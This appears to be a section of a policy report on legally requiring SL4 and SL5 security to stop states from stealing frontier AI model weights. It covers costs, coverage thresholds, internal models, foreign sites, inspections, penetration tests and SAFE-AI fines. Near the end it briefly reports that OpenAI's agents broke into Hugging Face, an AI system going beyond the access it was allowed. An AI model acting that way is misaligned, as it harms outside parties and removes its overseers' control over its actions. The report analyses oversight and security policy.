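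| Cost over five years | SL4 assumption | SL4 cost | SL5 assumption | SL5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra building cost | 5% of the price | $500 million | 20% of the price | $2 billion |
| Opening late | 3 months | $125 million | 12 months | $500 million |
| Guards, vetting, tests and certification | $50 million a year | $250 million | $200 million a year | $1 billion |
| Research delay | Work goes 5% slower | $1 billion | Work goes 20% slower | $4 billion |
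| Total | | $1.9 billion | | $7.5 billion |

Research delay is the largest cost at both levels only because of the assumed slowdowns. If SL5 slowed research by 5 percent, the delay would cost $1 billion, half as much as building. A regulator estimating the cost of a mandate should therefore measure the slowdown first, for example by having a few teams work under SL4 rules for several months and comparing their output with that of similar teams working without them.

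The dollar figure also understates what a developer might lose, because it values the lost work only at what that work cost. A 20 percent slowdown over five years puts a lab a year behind, and if its rivals face no such rule, that year could be worth far more than $4 billion.

Cost alone would not rule out SL5 for the richest developers. The table's total of $1.5 billion a year is 7.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Storing the weights at several sites costs more because each site needs the extra construction. That gives the company a reason to keep fewer copies, which also leaves a thief fewer places to attack.

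Retrofitting an existing site would change the building cost. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way to do it. A company that had to rebuild a working campus would also lose the use of it for a time. At Carnegie's rate, each week offline would cost the illustrative site about $10 million. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates the decision to shut systems down and clean them after a break-in.

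Governments could offset part of the cost of security without paying for construction. Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. Carnegie found that a site's returns depend more on how quickly it is connected to power than on energy prices or tax incentives. At Carnegie's rate, a secure campus that opened six months sooner would gain about $250 million, half the extra building cost assumed for SL4. Officials could offer this kind of help before Congress passed any mandate, and developers that received it would have less reason to see security as a source of delay.

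### What a law could demand, and when

A law passed in 2027 could require SL2 across a developer's company almost at once, since the measures are familiar and specialists agree on them. Within about a year, it could require SL3 for the systems that hold model weights. Thiergart estimates that most labs were already moving towards SL3 in 2025, and if NIST or CAISI adopted a standard like RAND's, inspectors could start from that.

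The law could also require preparation long before it required SL4 or SL5. RAND advises companies that need to climb several levels quickly to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while they are still finishing the lower ones. Legislators could apply that advice by requiring any new data centre meant for the most capable models to be designed so that its owner can isolate it later. They could also require each developer to tell the regulator when it plans to reach each level.

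SL4 is a reasonable requirement for 2028, but mainly for new sites. A statute enacted in mid-2027 would leave companies at most 18 months before the end of 2028, which is too little time to rebuild a large campus. The missing hardware is less of an obstacle than it appears, because RAND's SL4 list includes confidential computing only "when available". The missing definitions, such as what counts as an independent security layer, could cause more trouble, so the 2028 date depends on NIST supplying them in 2027.

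An SL5 site that only runs finished models might also be possible by 2028, if a government agency or a developer began a prototype in 2027. RAND's design gives some reason to think so, but no builder has yet shown how long construction takes. A law could fund the prototype and let agencies use it, but requiring every covered developer to have such a site by a fixed date would be premature.

The law can set only a goal, not a firm deadline, for training models at SL5 or serving millions of customers from an SL5 site. Both depend on chips that chip makers haven't finished designing, so a deadline could punish companies for a supplier's delay. Serving customers at that scale may also conflict with the cap on outgoing data.

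Congress could require a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, which is the task force's own goal. This would be a better legal duty than reaching SL5 by 2029. Officials could check most of the developer's preparations in advance by looking at its building plans, its vetting programme and the security features specified in its chip orders. If the chips arrived late, the regulator could tell which companies were waiting for them and which had never ordered them.

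## Which developers and models a mandate should cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A mandate needs a test that covers those firms, and any newcomer that catches up, without covering the many businesses and universities that also train models. Lawmakers and companies have used or proposed four tests: the computing power used to train a model, the company's size, the model's measured abilities, and whether the company has a government contract.

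### Training compute

The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU AI Act applies basic documentation and copyright duties to models that reach 10²³ operations, and its heaviest duties, including cybersecurity, to those that reach 10²⁵. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which is useful when the defences take years to build.

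A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover far fewer models than one of 10²⁵. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, a 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered Anthropic, whose Mythos model had led officials to discuss licensing that spring. But the figures are outside estimates, so the count may have missed some models above 10²⁶.

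A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $390 million run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would cost about $98 million after four years and $24 million after eight. SB 1047 addressed this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

Meanwhile, better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. RAND cited a past pace at which the compute needed halved every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The test would then cover companies far behind the frontier and miss some models whose abilities were once at the frontier.

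Ball and Ramakrishnan give the early example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning and from using more computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for rules that assume developers will keep scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data.

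Small models are also easier to steal. At the one megabyte per second assumed earlier, a 50-gigabyte model would take about 14 hours to copy out, compared with 11 days or more for a one-terabyte model.

Developers can also stay under the line by counting only some of their computation. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data, and 1 × 10²⁵ to repeat work after a failure. The first two total 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the American line, but all four total 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches would let developers game the system. It also supports counting the "teacher" model when a developer trains a new model on another model's answers.

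Compute therefore works best as a first filter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes following it with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training.

### Company size

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The compute condition excludes companies that only sell products built on other developers' models, and the financial condition excludes small developers. California and New York also combine compute and revenue thresholds, set at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

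Covering developers based on research spending, as an alternative to revenue, matters because a laboratory can have a valuable model before it has many customers. But Anthropic's test would not cover a developer with $300 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget, no matter what it had built.

A Michigan bill would set much lower thresholds. According to CSIS, it would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million to train. These thresholds might suit a duty to publish a safety plan, but they are too low for SL4. For a company spending $100 million a year on computing, the $50 million a year assumed earlier for guards, vetting and tests would equal half its computing budget.

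### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

A threshold based on a hacking benchmark is closer to the real concern than one based on size, because a model is worth stealing for its abilities. It would cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a large, mediocre one. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so it could miss a model that helps people make biological weapons or speeds up AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them.

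Keeping the criteria secret creates another problem, because a company that can't tell whether its next model will qualify has little reason to start building a secure data centre for it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework built on the order covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as unresolved. De Mooy points out that the government has long published simple technical limits in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

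### Contract status, and five developers compared

Contract status is the easiest test to apply because the government knows which companies it has contracts with. Section 1513 uses this test for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. But the dispute with Anthropic showed that the test can exclude a leading developer for reasons unrelated to how valuable its models are.

The table applies all four tests to five imaginary developers, with figures chosen for illustration. The column on company size uses Anthropic's combined test.

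| Developer | Training compute | Company size | Measured hacking ability | Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratory: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion in AI revenue | Covered at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered if it submits a closed model that qualifies | Covered if it supplies the Pentagon |
| European open-weight developer: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $300 million in revenue, $400 million in research | Covered only at 10²⁵ | Missed | Excluded because its models are open | Missed unless it supplies the Pentagon |
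| Chinese developer: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion in research | Covered only at 10²⁵, if it offers the model in Europe | Covered on paper | Missed, since it does not take part | Missed |
| Start-up adapting another company's model: 10²² operations of its own, $50 million in revenue | Missed, unless the law also counts the original model's compute | Missed | Covered if the adapted model is closed and qualifies, and it submits the model | Covered if it supplies the Pentagon |
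| University: 10²¹ operations, no AI revenue | Missed | Missed | Missed | Possibly covered, if it builds a system for the Pentagon |

The tests wrongly cover some of these developers. Requiring the European developer to keep its weights secret makes little sense once it has published them. A start-up that adapts an open model for the Pentagon could have to guard weights that anyone can download, and if it adapts a closed model through the owner's servers, it never holds the weights. A university could face the same duties as a defence contractor because of one research agreement.

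An American law could formally cover the Chinese developer, but American inspectors could not visit it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models. This gap matters less than it seems for a security mandate, because the main aim is to stop rival states from taking American work.

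The most serious gap involves a developer that isn't in the table. Suppose an American laboratory with no product trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, spends $800 million a year on research and keeps the model to itself. Neither the 10²⁶ test nor Anthropic's covers it. It has no Pentagon contract and need not submit its model for government review. A foreign intelligence service could find its weights as useful as those of a company that all four tests cover.

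### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

- Some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer may let a foreign state steal a powerful algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems. A rule about how to handle certain models would not cover either failure.
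- Models change faster than companies do. The law would not have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Legislators would also find it easier to keep track of a few large companies.
- Other laws already work this way. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug usually does not become riskier after it ships. They supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

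The comparison with banks suits security well, because a careless contractor can make a model easier to steal without changing the model itself. Weight security also depends on office networks, staff accounts and suppliers that serve every model the company builds. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse any particular set of duties, so their argument supports a way of defining who is covered but not a standard for defending against state attackers.

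Critics of size-based rules worry about the companies those rules leave out. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The bill's test was based on models, but his warning applies even more to a test based on spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier.

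This criticism is weaker when the aim is to prevent theft. If many small companies had equally dangerous models, a state could probably buy, download or build one instead of stealing it. The exception is a small company with a closed model that nobody else can match, such as a specialised tool for designing proteins or finding software flaws. To cover such a company, a regulator would need the power to designate it individually.

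Companies might also evade a spending test by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

A company-based rule can also be too broad. A conglomerate that develops frontier models may have hundreds of thousands of employees in unrelated businesses, few of whom need SL4 protection. The law could limit the duty to people, buildings and systems through which someone could reach the weights, the training process or sensitive research. An inspector would have to check that boundary, because attackers look for forgotten connections across it.

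Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a model triggers the law but the duties apply to the whole company. For example, any developer that had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to meet company-wide rules on staff and research secrets. Anthropic's framework is similar, with a security duty that covers the "full AI development environment", including weights, training systems and internal processes, and scales with the consequences of a breach. SAFE-AI's tiers, which also use compute, could work the same way.

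### When the duty begins

A spy can copy a model's weights well before training ends, because developers save partly trained copies, called checkpoints, during the run. A duty to protect weights that began at release would not cover the period when a thief would gain the longest head start.

Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models for review under the voluntary federal framework as close to public release as possible. During the review of up to 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security storage, with limited access and detailed logs of who used them. A security mandate would require these kinds of protection, but the framework's weakness is that they would begin after the developer might already have been training and using the model for months.

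A test based on a model's abilities has a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that these abilities are hardest to judge during training and sometimes cannot be determined until it ends. A test based on compute or planned spending can apply before training starts.

A newcomer would still need time to build its defences. Legislators could set two thresholds, one for planning and one for full compliance. If a developer doubled its research spending every year, a planning threshold of $250 million would give it two years' notice before it reached the compliance threshold of $1 billion. During that time it would have to design its data centre to the required standard and start vetting staff. Two years may be enough for SL3 and some SL4 measures, but not for a new SL5 site.

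### Models used only inside the company

A developer's most valuable model can be one it never sells, particularly if that model speeds up AI research. Several proposals leave out such models because they define coverage by release or sales.

The shutdown bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, for example, would cover a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train, earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and is offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The two lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. That breach involved a model that the bill would not have covered because OpenAI had not released it. Even a newly released model might not qualify until it had been on sale for a year, unless the law treated it as part of an older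 system.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, wants to close this gap in Executive Order 14409. It proposes that developers disclose any system, at any stage of development, that reaches the state-of-the-art level set by the classified benchmark. Anthropic's framework would require developers' published risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell.

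A security mandate need not protect every model equally. Large developers train many small models that would be of little use to a thief. A regulator could require the strictest controls for a developer's most capable models and for any smaller model trained to imitate them, with a lower standard for the rest. If imitations were exempt from the strictest controls, a developer could transfer much of a top model's capability into a smaller, less protected one.

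### Data-centre hosts, chip suppliers and foreign sites

A developer that rents computing power does not control the data centre's physical security or much of its hardware, so a mandate may need to cover the data centre's operator too. SB 1047 would have put duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA extend its voluntary industry partnerships to data centres that house frontier weights.

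The simplest rule would make each party responsible for what it controls. A host that accepted covered weights would have to meet the standard for its building, equipment and staff, while the developer would remain responsible for access to the weights and for choosing a compliant host. Anthropic's framework would similarly require independent evaluators and others with privileged access to models to have security that matches the sensitivity of that access. A government agency that received copies of the weights for testing should also have to meet the standard.

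Chip suppliers are responsible for hardware and don't usually hold model weights, so a duty to guard weights would not fit them. A law could instead require them to document the security features of chips sold for covered systems and to report serious flaws quickly. Developers would then have better information when choosing equipment, and inspectors would know whom to ask about a fault in a chip.

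The duty should cover weights stored in data centres abroad. Congress can regulate where an American company stores its models, even though it can't send inspectors into another country without permission. The law could allow covered weights at a foreign site only if the site's owner and the host government agreed to inspections. This condition would matter most where the host government was itself a possible attacker, since it could compel local staff to help. The drawback is that developers might have to serve some foreign customers from farther away or with weaker models.

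Allied countries would need their own rules for their developers, because a rival state could gain as much from stealing a French or British model as from stealing an equally good American one. The EU's lower compute threshold covers more of these developers, but its law doesn't specify which kinds of attacker they must defend against, so it may not make their models much harder to steal.

### Published and overtaken models

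If the duty of confidentiality ends for weights that a developer publishes, it should still cover the developer's unpublished models and research methods. The developer should also protect the official copy of the published weights from tampering, since users may otherwise download a version that an attacker has altered.

The government has not decided how to treat open models. The voluntary framework excludes them, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that officials were considering extending it to cover them. Biometric Update notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would count open release as deployment, so a developer above the bill's threshold could not publish a model without taking part in testing.

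Ending the security duty at publication gives developers an incentive to publish models to avoid the cost of guarding them. Few companies that make their money by selling access would do this with their best model, but a developer whose model was expensive to protect and earned little might. If legislators considered publication more dangerous than theft, they would have to regulate publication separately.

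A closed model also loses value once others overtake it. IAPS estimated that China's AI ecosystem was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, a longer lag than Epoch's four-month estimate for open models. A given model might therefore need the strictest protection for less than a year after training. If a developer trained a new leading model every four months and rivals took eight months to match each one, about two finished models would need the strictest protection at any time, plus the one in training.

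The duty should not end automatically after a set period, because an older model may remain the best at a dangerous task, or government agencies may still depend on it. A regulator could allow weaker protection for a model once the developer showed that a published model could do as well on the relevant tests and that no sensitive system still relied on the old one. The developer would still use its secure building for newer models.

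### Changing the thresholds without a new law

Congress rarely updates technical definitions quickly, so the proposals differ in how much an agency can change.

| Law or proposal | How coverage can change |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European AI Office can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution |
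| An abandoned clause of California's SB 53 | The attorney general could have recommended covering smaller developers, but only a new law could have done so |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and inflation would adjust the revenue figure |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common arrangement that would suit a mandate, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency fills in the details and updates them. If the general definition is too vague, companies may persuade a court that the agency has exceeded its powers. A statute would be safer from such a challenge if it listed the factors the agency could use, such as compute, spending and measured abilities, and limited how much the agency could change each threshold in a year.

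Congress may create the agency for this job. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that three proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

Legislators could also write a formula that updates the compute threshold automatically. For example, the law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest reported run of the past year. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run a year later used 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶. The agency would have to collect compute figures from every large developer, and publishing the threshold would reveal the size of the largest run. The threshold would also depend on the largest run rather than on how dangerous a model is, so the agency would still need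 to keep individual models covered after the threshold rose above them.

A higher threshold can take effect at once, because the companies it exempts have nothing to build. Lowering a threshold is harder, because a newly covered company may need years to reach SL4. The law could give such companies a fixed transition period, with SL2 due almost immediately and the higher levels later. Companies covered by a sudden designation would need the same kind of transition, but officials could require them to move an unusually dangerous model to a site that already met the standard.

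The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes sense for testing because it forces lawmakers to review what they have learned, but it could weaken a security requirement even before the requirement expired. A company planning a data centre in the fifth year might gamble that the requirement would lapse soon after the building opened. Congress could avoid this by letting the thresholds expire on a fixed date while keeping the duty in force for any site that already held covered weights.

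## Whether inspections and penalties would produce real security

Security duties in other industries have achieved little until outsiders checked compliance. It is harder to judge whether checks and fines could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because no American security regime for private companies was designed mainly to stop the strongest attacks a leading state could mount.

### What duties achieved elsewhere

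Defence contractors are the closest comparison, because they hold secrets that foreign spies want. The Pentagon gave them until 31 December 2017 to install a standard set of controls on networks that held sensitive but unclassified data, and it let them vouch for their own compliance. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network that January and February. The newspaper did not name the contractor, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had claimed to comply.

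In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors. According to Mitch and colleagues, many of the required controls were missing or poorly applied, and some contractors lacked multifactor authentication. The Pentagon then decided that many contractors would need an outside assessment under CMMC, its certification programme. Crowell & Moring note that many were still unprepared when CMMC took effect. Similarly, health regulators relied on self-assessment at first and found widespread noncompliance when they began auditing a sample of providers.

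Outside checks can also fail. Shops that accept payment cards must meet an industry security standard, and approved firms scan their websites for weaknesses. In a 2020 study, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built a test shop where they could plant 35 flaws. None of the six scanning services they tested fully followed the industry's guidelines, and some certified the shop while serious flaws remained. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shops and found that 86 percent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. Full assessments of large retailers are more thorough, but Target's chief executive said his company had passed one in September 2013, and criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from it before Christmas that year.

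The card industry also provides some of the best evidence that financial pressure works. In October 2015 the American card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud onto whichever of the bank or the shop had not adopted chip cards. Visa reported that by 2019 this fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. But the rule rewarded one well-understood control against a fraud that could be counted, and nobody can count thefts of model weights in the same way. Many criminals also switched to online purchases, where the chip doesn't help, just as a spy kept away from a company's weights might go after its research methods.

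Such before-and-after comparisons are rare, because companies seldom reveal how secure they are. Legislators also often acted after a run of incidents, and incidents might then have become somewhat less frequent even without a new law.

Most existing rules were also designed for threats other than foreign governments. The card standard is aimed at criminals, the chemical rules (which lapsed in 2023) were aimed at terrorists, and the electricity rules grew out of blackouts. Reactor owners do not have to defend against foreign governments. The rules for contractors' unclassified networks are meant to protect against spies, but they mostly require ordinary good practice.

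These cases are therefore useful evidence about SL2 and SL3. A law with independent checks could probably eliminate gaps like Microsoft's forgotten test account, but they are not evidence that the same methods would bring a company up to SL4 or SL5.

An AI regulator would have an advantage over the health department because it would have perhaps five to ten companies to watch and could know each of them well. The health department oversees more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose.

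### Checking for a theft that leaves no gap

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the theft doesn't show up as missing stock, as it would at a chemical plant. An inspector who visits after a year with no detected breaches can't tell whether the defences worked, nobody attacked, or a spy got in unnoticed.

Penetration tests help, but failing one is stronger evidence of weak defences than passing one is of strong defences. Suppose an inspector thinks a company is equally likely to have strong or weak defences. Strong defences would keep the testers out 99 times in 100, and weak ones would still keep them out 80 times in 100, because testers have weeks to get in and a state has years. If the testers fail to get in, the probability that the defences are strong rises only from 50 to 55 percent. If they get in, it falls to about 5 percent.

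Better testers make a pass more informative. If government hackers could break through weak defences 70 percent of the time, a pass would raise the inspector's confidence that the defences are strong to 77 percent. This is the main reason to have the NSA run the tests instead of an ordinary security firm. Even so, a regulator should not treat a pass as proof that a state attacker would fail, though it could treat a successful break-in as proof of a fault.

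SAFE-AI would also collect network scans and quarterly figures such as how long a company takes to detect an intrusion. The detection figure leaves out intruders the company never finds. If a company takes an hour to find each of nine intruders and never finds a tenth, its reported average is one hour. Inspectors could measure detection better by having testers move a dummy file the size of the weights, without warning the security team, and recording whether anyone notices.

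Nuclear regulation offers a partial model for inspecting an outcome. A 2005 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stage mock attacks on power plants at least once every three years. The commission decides in advance how many attackers a plant must be able to repel and what weapons and skills they have. An AI statute could similarly name OC4 as the threat and have testers imitate it.

A mock attack on an AI developer would be less realistic than a mock raid on a nuclear reactor, because the raid takes days, while an attack at OC4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale, involves up to 100 people, a year and $10 million. Testing five developers every year at that scale would cost up to $50 million annually. An equally realistic test at OC5, the highest level, could cost $1 billion per company, so probably nobody would run one.

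Inspectors can check many SL4 controls more easily than they can judge whether those controls would stop a state attacker. They can test whether data transfers can exceed the hardware cap, count the people who can reach the weights, and see whether the second layer of defence still works with the first switched off. Penalties could depend on faults found in these checks and on late reporting. If a state stole the weights, there would be an investigation, and the company would be fined only if investigators found a control missing or broken.

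### What SAFE-AI's fines would cost

SAFE-AI would give a company time to correct its faults before fining it. Mitch and colleagues suggest $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as gaps in documentation, and $500,000 to $10 million for repeated failures to install core controls. For critical violations, such as systemic failures or wilful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. They would cap total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, and suggest 2 percent.

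| Annual revenue | Cap at 2 percent | Days of daily fines before a critical violation reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | None; the first fine reaches it |
| $5 billion | $100 million | 18 |
| $20 billion | $400 million | 78 |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | 198 |

Once a company's fines reach the cap, further days of violation add nothing to them. Whether that matters depends on what compliance costs. Under the earlier assumptions, SL4 would cost a developer about $1.9 billion over five years, or $380 million a year, and SL5 would cost $1.5 billion a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would save slightly by complying with SL4 if it expected to pay the maximum fine every year. If the cap applied only once per violation, which the proposal leaves open, the company could save about $1.5 billion over five years by paying the fine instead of complying. At SL5,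 it would save money by breaking the law whether the cap applied annually or once per violation.

These sums assume that inspectors always catch the violation and impose the maximum fine. If the company had an even chance of escaping, its expected fine would be $200 million a year, well below the cost of SL4. Regulators also tend to fine less than the law allows. In 2019 the electricity industry's standards body fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its security rules. Press reports identified the company as Duke Energy, whose annual revenue was about $24 billion, making the fine roughly 0.04 percent of revenue. Mitch and colleagues found that the regimes they studied used punishment sparingly and mainly sought to get faults fixed.

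A cap of 2 percent of revenue also works badly for a laboratory with no product, because with no revenue its maximum penalty would be zero. European privacy law avoids this by setting the maximum at 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. For AI developers, Congress could base the cap on revenue or research spending, whichever is larger.

Suspending training would hurt a developer much more. One that spends $4 billion a year on research would waste up to $333 million for each month that a halt left its researchers and chips idle, so its losses could match the $400 million cap in about 36 days. Those losses would keep growing until it complied, and it would also fall behind its rivals. A suspension would hurt a laboratory without revenue as much as a large company.

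Officials might hesitate to order a halt, because it could help Chinese developers catch up and delay models that the government itself wanted. A company that knew officials might hesitate might not take the threat seriously. However, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, in a dispute that was not about weight security.

Congress could make security a condition of training, so that enforcement would not rely on an official's willingness to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that legislation could require companies to solve the problem of weight theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks the idea could win bipartisan support but warns that a presidential veto would be hard to overcome. Under such a rule, a company would need an approved security plan before each major training run. If the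 regulator did nothing, the company would wait, whereas under a system of fines it would carry on.

The condition would cause problems if the regulator were slow. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell behind on applications, and some agencies used services it had not certified. A developer waiting months for an inspection could fairly complain, and Congress would come under pressure to waive the rule.

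### Who would inspect

Mitch and colleagues would give the job to a strengthened CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is poorly placed to take on more work. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. Companies work with it voluntarily, so it cannot demand entry to their laboratories, and it has no power to fine them.

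CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Money is the easier problem. If an inspector cost $250,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people, or eight for each of five developers. That would be a far better ratio than the health department has, but it would leave nothing for the centre's current model testing. ClearanceJobs reported that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise a larger budget of $100 million a year, but for voluntary guidelines and model evaluations. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a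 bill to write the centre into law. Neither measure would create inspectors with legal powers.

Qualified inspectors would be hard to find. They would have to understand training clusters, espionage and physical security, and would need a security clearance to learn how states attack. Frontier developers can pay such people much more than the government does.

The centre's independence is also a concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

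A White House in a dispute with a company could also order harsh inspections. The Senate-confirmed board in SAFE-AI might give inspectors some protection from pressure to be either too harsh or too lenient.

The NSA has skills that CAISI lacks, but companies would be less open with testers who could also punish them. The NSA would be more useful if it only ran the tests and another body decided on penalties. That body would need staff cleared to read the NSA's classified results.

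Private auditors could start sooner, and the largest developers have already agreed to hire some. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditor's job is to monitor model safety, and the published terms include nothing about keeping out foreign spies.

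OpenAI's first agreements with outside assessors show how much the terms of access matter. In November it named four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and can withhold information because of security risks or to protect intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An inspector checking for theft would most need to see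 the information that OpenAI may withhold.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, and the Associated Press notes that developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

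Limited time on site is another weakness. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days in all at OpenAI, far less than the eight months CISA spent assessing a federal agency. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

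Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours binding rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI developers. It proposes that the government do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms it approves, while keeping the power to step in. Starting with the government makes even more sense for security against state attackers, where the relevant knowledge is mostly classified.

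The regulator would have to check auditors' competence before approving them. It could test them much as Rahaman and colleagues tested the card industry's scanners, by planting known faults in a mock laboratory and approving only the firms that found them. It could also assign auditors to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry, so that auditors could not win more business by being lenient.
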